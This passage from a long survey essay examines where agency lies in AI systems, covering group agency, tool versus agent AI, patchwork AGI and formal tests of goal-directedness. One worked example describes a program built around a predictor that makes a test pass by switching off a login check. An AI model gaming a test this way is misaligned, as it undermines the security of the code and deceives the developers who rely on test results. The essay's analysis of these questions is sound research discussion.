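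Their argument draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual judgements. Suppose three instances of a model review a code change. The rule is to accept the change only if the code is correct and the tests are adequate.

| | Is the code correct? | Are the tests adequate? | Accept the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
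| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each reviewer is consistent, their majority judgements are inconsistent, because most reviewers think each condition is met but most also want to reject the change. To act on consistent judgements, the group needs another procedure, such as voting only on the two conditions and deriving the decision from the results. The group would then accept a change that two of its three members wanted to reject, so we couldn't work out its decision just by counting how many members favoured the change.

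This shows that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. It doesn't show that the group has anything besides its members and the procedure they follow, and List and Pettit don't claim that it does. List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic". *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares group agents with AI systems because both are non-human, pursue goals and can make a difference to society. The comparison supports the system-level conception only if an AI system resembles a company rather than a single employee.

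People who prefer the individual-agent conception can use the requirement of consistency to support their own view. They may argue that an agent acts on a set of goals that it can put in order when they conflict. The participants in a large system have different goals, and often nothing puts those goals in order, so on this argument the participants are agents and the system is not. In a market, for example, buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, but the market as a whole has no preferred price.

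This is a good reason not to call a market an agent, but in other cases shared goals favor treating the larger system as one agent. In the login repair, the sub-agent gets its goal from the first instance, which gets its own from the developer's request. Judged by their goals, the two instances and the scaffold look more like one agent than two. The developer is harder to place, because he or she wants the test to pass but also has goals unrelated to the repair.

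Requiring an agent to have completely unified goals would be too strict, since a smoker who wants both to smoke and to quit is still one person. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) mentions Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of specialised, semi-independent parts. If Minsky is right, a person is also a system whose parts can work against each other. Unity of goals would then be a matter of degree, for people as well as for software, and somebody would have to decide how much unity is enough for a system to count as one agent.

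### More agency, or more ability, than any of the parts

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that a system can be more agentic than any of its components. These researchers, at IBM, say that a system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions:

- It can generate actions directed at some objective, using information from its environment.
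- It can represent how its actions are related to outcomes.
- It can adapt when that relationship changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

The three conditions for functional agency exclude the thermostat, which has no model of outcomes and can't adapt. If one were wired backwards, so that the signal for heating switched on the cooling, it would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely. A language model has a limited form of functional agency, because it can adjust to its context but its only model of outcomes is the associations it has learned between prompts and responses. The conditions concern the choice of means, so a system can meet them even if somebody else supplies its goal. This avoids the problem, in Franklin and Graesser's definition, of deciding whether a software agent's agenda is its own.

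Miehling and colleagues give the example of an agent that divides up a task and assigns part of it to another agent. They argue that each agent alone can only choose how to reach a goal it is given, but that the two together have some freedom to set goals. The longer the chain of delegation, the less the user's original request constrains the goals at the end of it. This is a reasonable worry about sub-agents, but the example doesn't quite show that the pair has an ability that neither agent has alone, since the agent that wrote the subtask could already set a goal for another agent.

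Their other examples are more speculative. They use research on infants, brains and human groups to suggest how causal reasoning could emerge from interactions between simpler agents, but they say such effects aren't automatic. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) goes further and presents agency as "a distributed and self-maintaining property" of systems that revise their own goals. The coding agent in the login repair doesn't obviously revise its own goals. It works on the failing test until the model produces a report, and then it stops.

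*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), is about ability more than agency. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform, may first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents, none of which is generally intelligent. Part of their argument is that the most capable general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will choose cheaper, specialised agents, and standard protocols will let those agents find one another and exchange work.

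Tomašev and colleagues say that a group of agents can perform financial analysis although no member can. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work, agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

A single agent with three tools (a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code) could produce the same report, and agent A may relate to the other three agents much as a single agent relates to its tools. Wholes also commonly do what their parts can't. A car can carry people to work, which neither its engine nor its wheels can do alone, but this doesn't make the car an agent.

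Tomašev and colleagues distinguish groups that act as coherent agents, as companies do, from systems such as financial markets, in which many separate decisions combine through prices. They describe patchwork AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. If it took the form of a market, it could be generally capable without being an agent. The signs they would look for are mostly signs of ability rather than agency. These include a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects, and a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information. They add that patchwork AGI may arrive at no clear moment.

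They also consider systems that include people. If the agents set the objectives and pay human experts to do narrow jobs, the whole system would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. The system would then call on the developer in the login repair when needed, much as it calls on the file reader.

### Whether the system view makes everything an agent

If the coding agent includes its scaffold because the scaffold contributes to the repair, then by the same reasoning it seems to include the provider's servers, the power station and the people who designed the programming language. Critics can also object that the system view implies that agents are everywhere, since almost anything is part of some system that responds to its surroundings. Adams and Aizawa raise a version of this objection by asking whether a rock would be part of a person's memory if that person always carried it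 and trusted it implicitly.

None of the theories described above has to count everything that causally contributes to an action as part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers require information that is easily available and that the person relies on. This excludes a rock, which contains no addresses, and a power station, which supplies electricity to the repair but no information about the login code. List and Pettit's conditions exclude a crowd waiting for a bus, because the crowd as a whole doesn't represent anything or try to bring anything about. Miehling and colleagues exclude anything that can't adapt.

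Some odd cases remain. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about the customer's favourite meals. A thermostat arguably meets List and Pettit's conditions, since it has a temperature reading, a setting and a switch. But Russell and Norvig's definition also includes the thermostat, and that definition does not favour large systems. Counting too many things as agents is a problem for any definition with loose conditions, whether it is used to place agency in one entity or in the whole system. A familiar remedy, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to call something an agent only when doing so helps us predict it.

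Stopping the expansion at a precise place is harder. The conditions exclude the power station, but they don't determine whether the developer who approves the edits is inside the system. Clark and Chalmers accept that some cases may have no definite answer, but they think other cases are still clear.

### Doing without agents

Gardner and Baulin suggest that AI researchers may be better off with theories that don't mention agents. They distinguish "agentic" systems, which give the impression of pursuing goals on their own, from "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves. At present only living things are agential. The coding agent would be agentic in their sense, a kind of agency they describe as a facade.

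They argue in part that talk of agents adds nothing to the mathematics. A language model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and words like "belief" and "planning" don't make the description of those calculations more exact. They also suspect that the boundary around an agent reflects a human habit of dividing the world into objects with edges. They would rather study how whole systems behave, how systems build models of the world, and how physical materials can compute.

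If the argument about mathematics worked, it would also show that people have no beliefs, because a complete description of someone's brain cells wouldn't mention any. A description can also be useful without being exact. Someone who knows that the coding agent is trying to make a test pass can predict that it will run the test again after an edit, which would be very hard to predict from the numbers.

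Dropping the word "agent" wouldn't remove the boundary problem either. Gardner and Baulin acknowledge that the boundaries of agential systems are hard to define and that responsibility is hard to assign when control is widely distributed. They are also more cautious than their title suggests, and argue against abandoning agent frameworks before there are well-tested alternatives. They cite Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should take down a fence before finding out why it is there.

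### Tools and agents

Another way to avoid the problem would be to build powerful systems that aren't agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this possibility in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the result to a person, perhaps with alternatives and their likely effects. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it finds a route but doesn't drive the car.

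Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a driver can easily check a route, but a plan for something like a new technology could have too many consequences for anyone to read. The tool would have to select the ones that mattered to the user, and it could only do this safely with a good model of what the user cared about. Building such a tool could therefore involve many of the same problems as building a safe agent. The login repair has a small version of this problem, since the developer approves an edit after a quick glance at whatever the screen displays.

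Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents even if people could build both. Part of the reason is speed, since a company that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't. Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more capable, because the system can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. Claude Code now runs in automatic mode by default, which is a step in the direction Branwen expected. But one product's default setting is weak evidence of a general law, and many people still use language models only to answer questions.

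Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes an alternative to a single powerful agent. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, Drexler expects superintelligent abilities to come from coordinating many services, each with a bounded task. For example, one service might design a circuit and another might test the design. Drexler argues that such a collection need not behave like one agent with one goal, particularly if competing providers supply the services. Tomašev and colleagues start from a similar picture but are less reassured, because a collection of limited services might become generally capable without anyone noticing.

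In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which resembles Karnofsky's tool and is designed to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities rather than confident assertions. The system would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research or to check the actions an AI agent proposed.

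### Putting a loop around a non-agentic component

A system like this may not stay harmless when somebody builds it into a larger one. Suppose a predictor only answers questions such as "How likely is this test to pass if someone makes this edit?" A programmer writes a short program around it. The program collects possible edits from another source, asks the predictor about each, makes the edit with the highest probability of success, runs the test, adds the result to the predictor's data and repeats. In symbols, the edit it makes is

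*a\** = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> P(*G* | *a*, *D*),

where *a* is a possible edit, *G* is the event that the test passes, *D* is the data so far, and "argmax" means the edit for which the probability is highest. Karnofsky's tool could do this calculation too. The program differs from it only in making the edit instead of displaying it.

Suppose the predictor gives three possible edits probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 of passing the test, and the third would pass by switching off the login check. The program makes the third edit because it has the highest probability. The predictor has not changed, and its answers are accurate, but it is now part of a system that selects actions by their expected results.

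This larger system meets Miehling and colleagues' three conditions. It generates actions, uses the predictor as a model of outcomes, and changes its behaviour as results come in. The predictor doesn't select edits, and the program can't evaluate them without the predictor. The predictor itself is non-agentic, but that doesn't determine whether a system containing it is an agent. This seems to be the clearest case for the system-level conception, and it doesn't depend on claims about minds or markets.

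With a few different lines of ordinary code, the same predictor could make the system safer. The programmer could have the program use the predictor to estimate the probability that each edit would let in an unauthorised user, and reject any edit above 1 per cent. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.5 and 90 per cent, the program rejects the third edit and makes the second. Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail in roughly this way.

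The example doesn't settle the question for the language models in today's coding agents. The predictor had no tendency to pursue goals, so the program had to supply one. Developers train many current models to complete tasks with tools, and such a model would probably produce tool calls aimed at passing the test in almost any scaffold that accepted them. If so, much of what makes the system goal-directed is in the model's weights, and the scaffold mainly supplies the means to act. A defender of the individual-agent conception could then say that the model is the agent, even though the predictor was not.

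There is still a practical reason to prefer a non-agentic component. If the predictor has no goals, it won't add the loop itself, so somebody has to decide to add it. The main risk then comes from the people who build things around the predictor, and whether that is an improvement depends on who they are and whether anyone supervises them.

### Agency as something observers attribute

All of these arguments assume that there is a fact, however complicated, about where agency is. Many social scientists would not start from that assumption. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status that people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, and that it depends on the observer and the social setting. They consider it incoherent to treat agency as a property of an AI model, and equally mistaken to say that models are acquiring more of it. They quote the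 anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

Timaite and Castelle draw some of their evidence from grammar. In certain languages, including Samoan, speakers mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw a rock" and "the boy fell." Anthropologists can use these markings to see whom and what people treat as agents, and in which situations. They also cite a study in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others didn't.

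The sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer or a door closer. Timaite and Castelle find this unhelpful because attributing agency to objects can draw attention away from the people responsible for them. They prefer the approach of the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who study how people come to treat an AI system as an agent that can answer for its actions. Anicker and colleagues call this process "social licensing".

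Attributions of agency vary, but they may still be right or wrong. People used to disagree about whether whales were fish, and some of them were mistaken. We could test whether a coding agent adapts when its tools start behaving differently, and the result wouldn't depend on what anyone called it. Attribution explains the boundary better than it explains agency itself. When a system's workings don't settle where the boundary lies, as with the notes file, the purposes of the person drawing it may be the only basis for deciding.

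Those purposes can include avoiding blame. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their products are agents, because it may then be easier to hold the product responsible than the company. They criticise Chan and colleagues for writing about "increasing agency", although Chan and colleagues insist that the phrase does not shift responsibility away from people. The warning still applies to readers who skip that qualification. After the bad edit to the login code, the company that sells the coding agent might report that the agent made a mistake, the developer's employer might blame the company, and a customer whose account an intruder had emptied might blame both, even if they all agreed about every entry in the log.

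## Formal tests for finding an agent inside a system

Several groups of researchers have tried to find ways to calculate whether a system contains an agent, and where. Some methods need only a record of what the system did, while others require experiments on it. Most build on Dennett's idea that we should call something an agent when doing so helps us predict it.

### Predicting a system from its goals

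Dennett distinguishes several strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of. In the design stance, we rely on how it is supposed to work. In the intentional stance, we predict it by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" that acts on its beliefs and desires.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three examples. Physics is the better guide to a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule (start heating when the room is too cold) and the goal (keep the room near the set temperature) are about equally short. The third example is a game-playing computer. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well by reacting to the board without searching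 ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

On this view, something can be an agent with nothing inside it that resembles a belief. It counts as an agent if we can predict its behavior better from goals than from mechanisms.

### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues make this comparison precise. A device hypothesis gives a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis gives a goal, and predicts that the system will usually choose the action that serves it best. Let *M*<sub>d</sub> be the probability of the observed actions under the device hypotheses, averaged with a weight for how plausible each one was beforehand, and let *M*<sub>g</sub> be the same average for the agent hypotheses. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

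P(agent | record) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

Suppose a cleaning robot makes ten moves on a grid, each in one of four directions, and every move follows the only shortest route to its charger. The agent hypothesis is that the robot is trying to reach the charger and picks the best direction with probability 0.8. The device hypothesis is that it moves at random, picking each direction with probability 0.25. The ten moves have probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.107, under the agent hypothesis, and 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.00000095, under the device hypothesis. The ratio is 3.2<sup>10</sup>, about 112,600 to 1, so if the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot is an agent is now about 0.99999.

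We can also consider a device that turns towards the strongest radio signal, and assume that the charger emits it. This rule also gives each observed move a probability of 0.8. If we compare the agent hypothesis with this device alone, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the ten moves favour neither hypothesis. If the random device and the signal follower share the weight equally, the ratio is 2 to 1, and it stays there even after a thousand similar moves. If the signal follower gets a thousandth of the weight, the ratio is about 990 to 1 after ten moves and can never exceed 1,000 to 1.

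The answer therefore depends on how plausible we thought the signal follower was at the start, and watching more moves of the same kind won't change that. To tell the two apart, we would have to put a wall between the robot and its charger. A signal follower would keep pushing against the wall, while a robot that planned its route would go around it.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a simulated triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons, and the device hypotheses were rules that determined each move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was better by a factor of more than 200 million. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was better by a factor of about 940. The agent explanation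 was also better, by a factor of almost 100,000, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because something without a goal would rarely get there.

These results match intuition, but others depend heavily on the list of hypotheses. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The agent explanation was much more probable than the device explanation if agents could change their goals, and less probable if they couldn't. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, although neither kind of explanation fitted well, because the method has no category for things that are neither.

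A more general version of the method would consider every program a computer could run, giving more weight to shorter ones. But one such program is an interpreter that takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Orseau and colleagues point out that any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device, and that this lengthens the description by no more than the length of the interpreter. To weaken this effect, they suggest also penalising slow programs.

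None of these calculations finds a boundary. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so someone has to decide what the system is before running the test.

### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. For example, a company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper argues that a record of behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent, because a system can do the best thing by accident. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

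The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (*X*) matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

Each of these variables has a "mechanism variable" that describes how its value comes about. For *X* it is the slipperiness *p*, for *U* it is the cheese probability *q*, and for *D* it is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter who changes *p* or *q* changes what the mouse's actions lead to:

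| Setting | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| *p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| *p* = 0.25, *q* = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

The mouse has to know about the change, perhaps by learning over many trials. The procedure then works as follows:

1. The experimenter changes one variable at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow to any variable that responds. This gives arrows from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. It also gives arrows from *p* and from *q* to the decision rule, since the mouse changes its rule when either of them changes.
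2. The experimenter tests whether the mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake. Nothing in the model lies downstream of *U*, so the response to *q* can't depend on any further effect. The response does disappear if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks "terminal".
3. The experimenter applies the same test to the ice. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to *p*. The arrow from *p* isn't terminal, so the mouse cares about its position only as a means.
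4. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads to its mechanism, and a utility (something the agent values) if a terminal arrow leads from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The result is one agent, which decides *D* and values *U*. Unlike Orseau's method, this procedure can pick out an agent's decisions and goals from a set of variables without anyone naming them in advance. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions, such as that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can set each mechanism freely.

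An ordinary thermostat fails this test, as it fails Miehling and colleagues' conditions, because it can't adapt to a heater that cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about such a heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because nothing changes it after training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This supports a version of the system-level conception in which the system also includes the earlier process that created it.

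The number of agents can depend on how much detail the model includes. In an actor-critic system, a standard design in reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) predicts the reward for each action and another (the actor) uses those predictions to choose actions. In a detailed model, the procedure finds two agents, because the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor aims for high predicted reward. In a model with fewer variables, it finds one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions but reject a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

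Which variables count as the decision and the goal also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues model a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only correctness makes the thermometer the goal.

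### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

The mouse either passes Kenton's test or fails it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no answer with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), and avoids having to label variables as mechanisms by hand. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it has a certain goal than if we assume that it chooses at random.

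To be fair to incompetent agents, they consider every level of skill at pursuing the goal. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal and the skill. The score uses whichever level predicts best:

MEG = max<sub>*π*</sub> E[Σ (log *π*(*D* | what the system observes) − log(1/*n*))],

where *π* is one of these predicted behaviours, *n* is the number of options for each decision *D*, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

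If a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction that treats the mouse's choice as a coin toss averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

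A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give the score for such behaviour a negative sign. Multiplying all the values in the goal by ten doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in a small simulated world where an agent walks to a target beside a cliff in a wind. The score fell as the agent made more random moves. It also fell as the target grew, even for an agent that played perfectly, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. In this sense, MEG measures evidence of goal pursuit rather than an inner drive. It also depends only on what a system does, so a robot that follows a radio signal would score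 as high as one that planned the same moves.

The choice of variables is a problem here too. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the highest possible score if its "goal" is defined as performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. A system may also get a misleadingly low score if researchers don't measure what it is aiming at. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different surroundings.

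### Agents made of the same stuff as the world

All these methods assume that we can say what goes into the agent and what comes out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that real agents don't have such clearly defined inputs and outputs. They compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the real world. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can treat himself as indivisible because nothing in the game can change him. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she is made of parts that can change or work against her.

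The theory of rational agents mostly describes agents like Alexei, who are separate from their environment. Its best-known ideal is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical agent, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The paper also studies a variant that models its own actions and observations as one joint sequence, with mixed results. Many people had assumed that this simple fix would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

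Copies also make it harder to say where an agent's boundary lies. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should act as if it controlled both itself and a second robot that runs the same program and has had the same experiences. The answer depends on where the robot draws the boundary around itself. Instances of a language model can come close to this situation when they share weights and have similar contexts.

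Embeddedness also makes it hard to say what an agent would have done. If Emmy knows for certain that she will take a ten-dollar bill instead of a five-dollar bill, taking the five has probability zero. To calculate what would follow from taking it, she would have to divide zero by zero. An outside experimenter can avoid this problem by moving the cheese and watching the mouse. Demski and Garrabrant's argument is therefore stronger against theories of how an agent should reason about itself than against tests that someone else runs. The experimenter still has to decide what to count as the mouse's inputs and outputs, but an approximate boundary may be enough.

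Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to find an agent's boundary without assuming where it is. He imagines a simple universe in which the same laws apply everywhere, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Certain groups of cells, called gliders, seem to travel across the grid. Before asking whether a glider acts or has goals, we need to know which cells belong to it at each moment. Biehl found no accepted formal way to identify those cells for the kind of process he studied.

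A fixed set of cells can't be the agent, because a glider leaves its old cells behind. An entity must also be able to have parts, and to be different or absent if the universe starts differently. Biehl therefore looks for patterns across space and time in which every part makes the other parts more probable. For example, suppose that two cells are each on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on 25 per cent of the time. If both are on 40 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, so each cell being on makes the other more likely to be on. For a larger pattern, Biehl calculates this ratio for every possible way of dividing the pattern into parts. The pattern counts as an entity only if the lowest ratio is above 1.

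A soap bubble also passes this test, so the test can only identify possible agents. Biehl defines action and perception for such entities but leaves goals for later work. He worked out full examples only for two variables over three time steps, and the calculation isn't feasible for large systems without major approximations.

His argument against fixed sets of cells does apply to software. If each request in a coding session carries the whole conversation, a different server could handle each one and the session would still continue. An observer who identified the agent with one machine would lose track of it, much as an observer who watched a fixed set of cells would lose track of the glider.

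### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

If every test needs someone to choose a boundary, a set of variables or a list of hypotheses, perhaps there is no fact about agency apart from those choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a position close to this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, much as we can with speed. Their frame consists of four commitments, one for each of the properties they take, with small changes, from Barandiaran and colleagues. They say their argument is philosophical and that they have no formal proof.

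Abel and colleagues begin their case about boundaries with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. They also rely on Jiang (2019). *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* shows that basic quantities in reinforcement learning change if we move a processing step from the agent to the environment. This shows that the quantities depend on the boundary, but not that they are arbitrary. The weight of a suitcase also depends on whether we include its contents, and that doesn't make the weight arbitrary. Jiang also analyzes one learning algorithm whose guarantees stay the same wherever the boundary is, so not everything worth knowing depends on it. Abel and colleagues anticipate the reply that a new boundary simply picks out a different agent, and they say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries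 alone.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. On this requirement, Abel and colleagues use Kenton's finding that the result depends on the chosen variables, and claim that one choice can reveal an agent where another reveals none. The thermometer example doesn't quite show this, because all three models of it contain a decision and a goal. A model could miss the mouse's agency by leaving out both the cheese and the mouse's position, but this seems to be a problem of missing information that adding variables would correct. The argument is stronger for cases like the actor-critic system, where the detailed and simpler models are both accurate but differ on the number of agents.

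Their argument about goals is the most convincing. Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. The cleaning robot example supports this, since the answer depended on the weight of the signal follower. However, scientists need a preference for simplicity to draw almost any conclusion from data, so if needing one makes agency relative, most of science is relative too. The choice of principle matters most in close cases such as the thermostat, and much less when one explanation is better by a factor of millions.

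The last property is adaptivity. A system with a fixed rule from inputs to outputs changes its output when its input changes, but it doesn't change its rule. Abel and colleagues infer that whether such a system adapts depends on the frame. It seems simpler to say that "adapt" can mean either changing the output or changing the rule. The question has a definite answer once we say which one we mean.

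These arguments support the view that a claim about agency is incomplete until somebody specifies the system, the variables and the standard for having a goal, but they don't show that all such specifications are equally good. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one could favour frames that predict or explain well. That rule would rank a frame in which the mouse wants cheese above one in which the rock wants to look like a rock.

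*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical. It stresses that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether behaviour can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), argues that a theory of agency should cover systems like thermostats even if they only behave as if they were agents. It notes that the formal conditions for treating a system as if it had consistent beliefs are fairly weak. Meeting them is therefore little evidence by itself that a system is special.

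### Tests on language-model agents

Most of this work concerns mice, triangles and thermostats. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues used only small gridworlds, and try a related method in more complex environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies tests of this kind to agents built on language models. It starts with ordinary tests of ability, then changes the environment in controlled ways and sets tasks with several goals to see whether behaviour that looks goal-directed carries over. It also probes the model's internal activity for information about the task.

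Changing the environment, such as by putting a wall in front of the cleaning robot, can separate hypotheses that a single record of behavior can't. Probing a system's internal representations could help distinguish a planner from a device that makes the same moves without planning. The results need careful interpretation, because a system can represent a goal without pursuing it, as a chess commentator does with the goals of both players.

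A different kind of test looks for properties of a whole group. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recounts an experiment from Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) on groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

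Riedl used a method called information decomposition, which separates the information that members of a group carry individually from the information that only their combination carries, called synergy. For example, suppose two switches control a hall light, which is on only when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one doesn't help us predict whether the light is on, but knowing both positions is enough to be certain. In the experiment, telling agents to think about the other agents made the groups' collective behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when the members both worked in line with one another and contributed different things.

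This is better evidence for the system-level conception than a comparison of scores, because a group can beat a single agent just by making more attempts. But synergy isn't enough to make a group an agent, since the two switches have it too and they aren't an agent. To count as an agent in its own right, a group would have to pass some further test, such as adapting when the consequences of its actions change.

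### The coding agent under the tests

Orseau's method could give different answers for the login repair depending on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the model alone, its outputs are words. The goal of making the test pass predicts their exact wording poorly, and a rival hypothesis based on another language model, trained only to imitate text, would probably predict it better. If the system includes the scaffold, its outputs are commands and edits that run the test, read the relevant files, change the code and run the test again. The goal predicts these fairly well, but a fixed script that follows the same steps would explain this one repair equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to see repairs in which the script fails, such as one where the fault is in a file that the script never opens.

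The same choice affects MacDermott's measure. If we treat the model's text as the decisions, the scaffold as part of the environment and the test result as the goal, the model could get a positive score, because its text leads to edits. If we remove the scaffold, the score has to be zero, because the text can't affect the test result. The claim that a model on its own isn't an agent could then mean that it has no influence on the outcome, even though it may have tendencies.

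Scores for different boundaries also have different maximums. Suppose the whole system makes six decisions with five options each. Its highest possible score is 6 × ln 5, or about 9.7. If the model produces 200 pieces of text, each chosen from 50,000 possibilities, its highest possible score is 200 × ln 50,000, or about 2,164. A higher score for the model therefore wouldn't mean that it was more goal-directed than the whole system.

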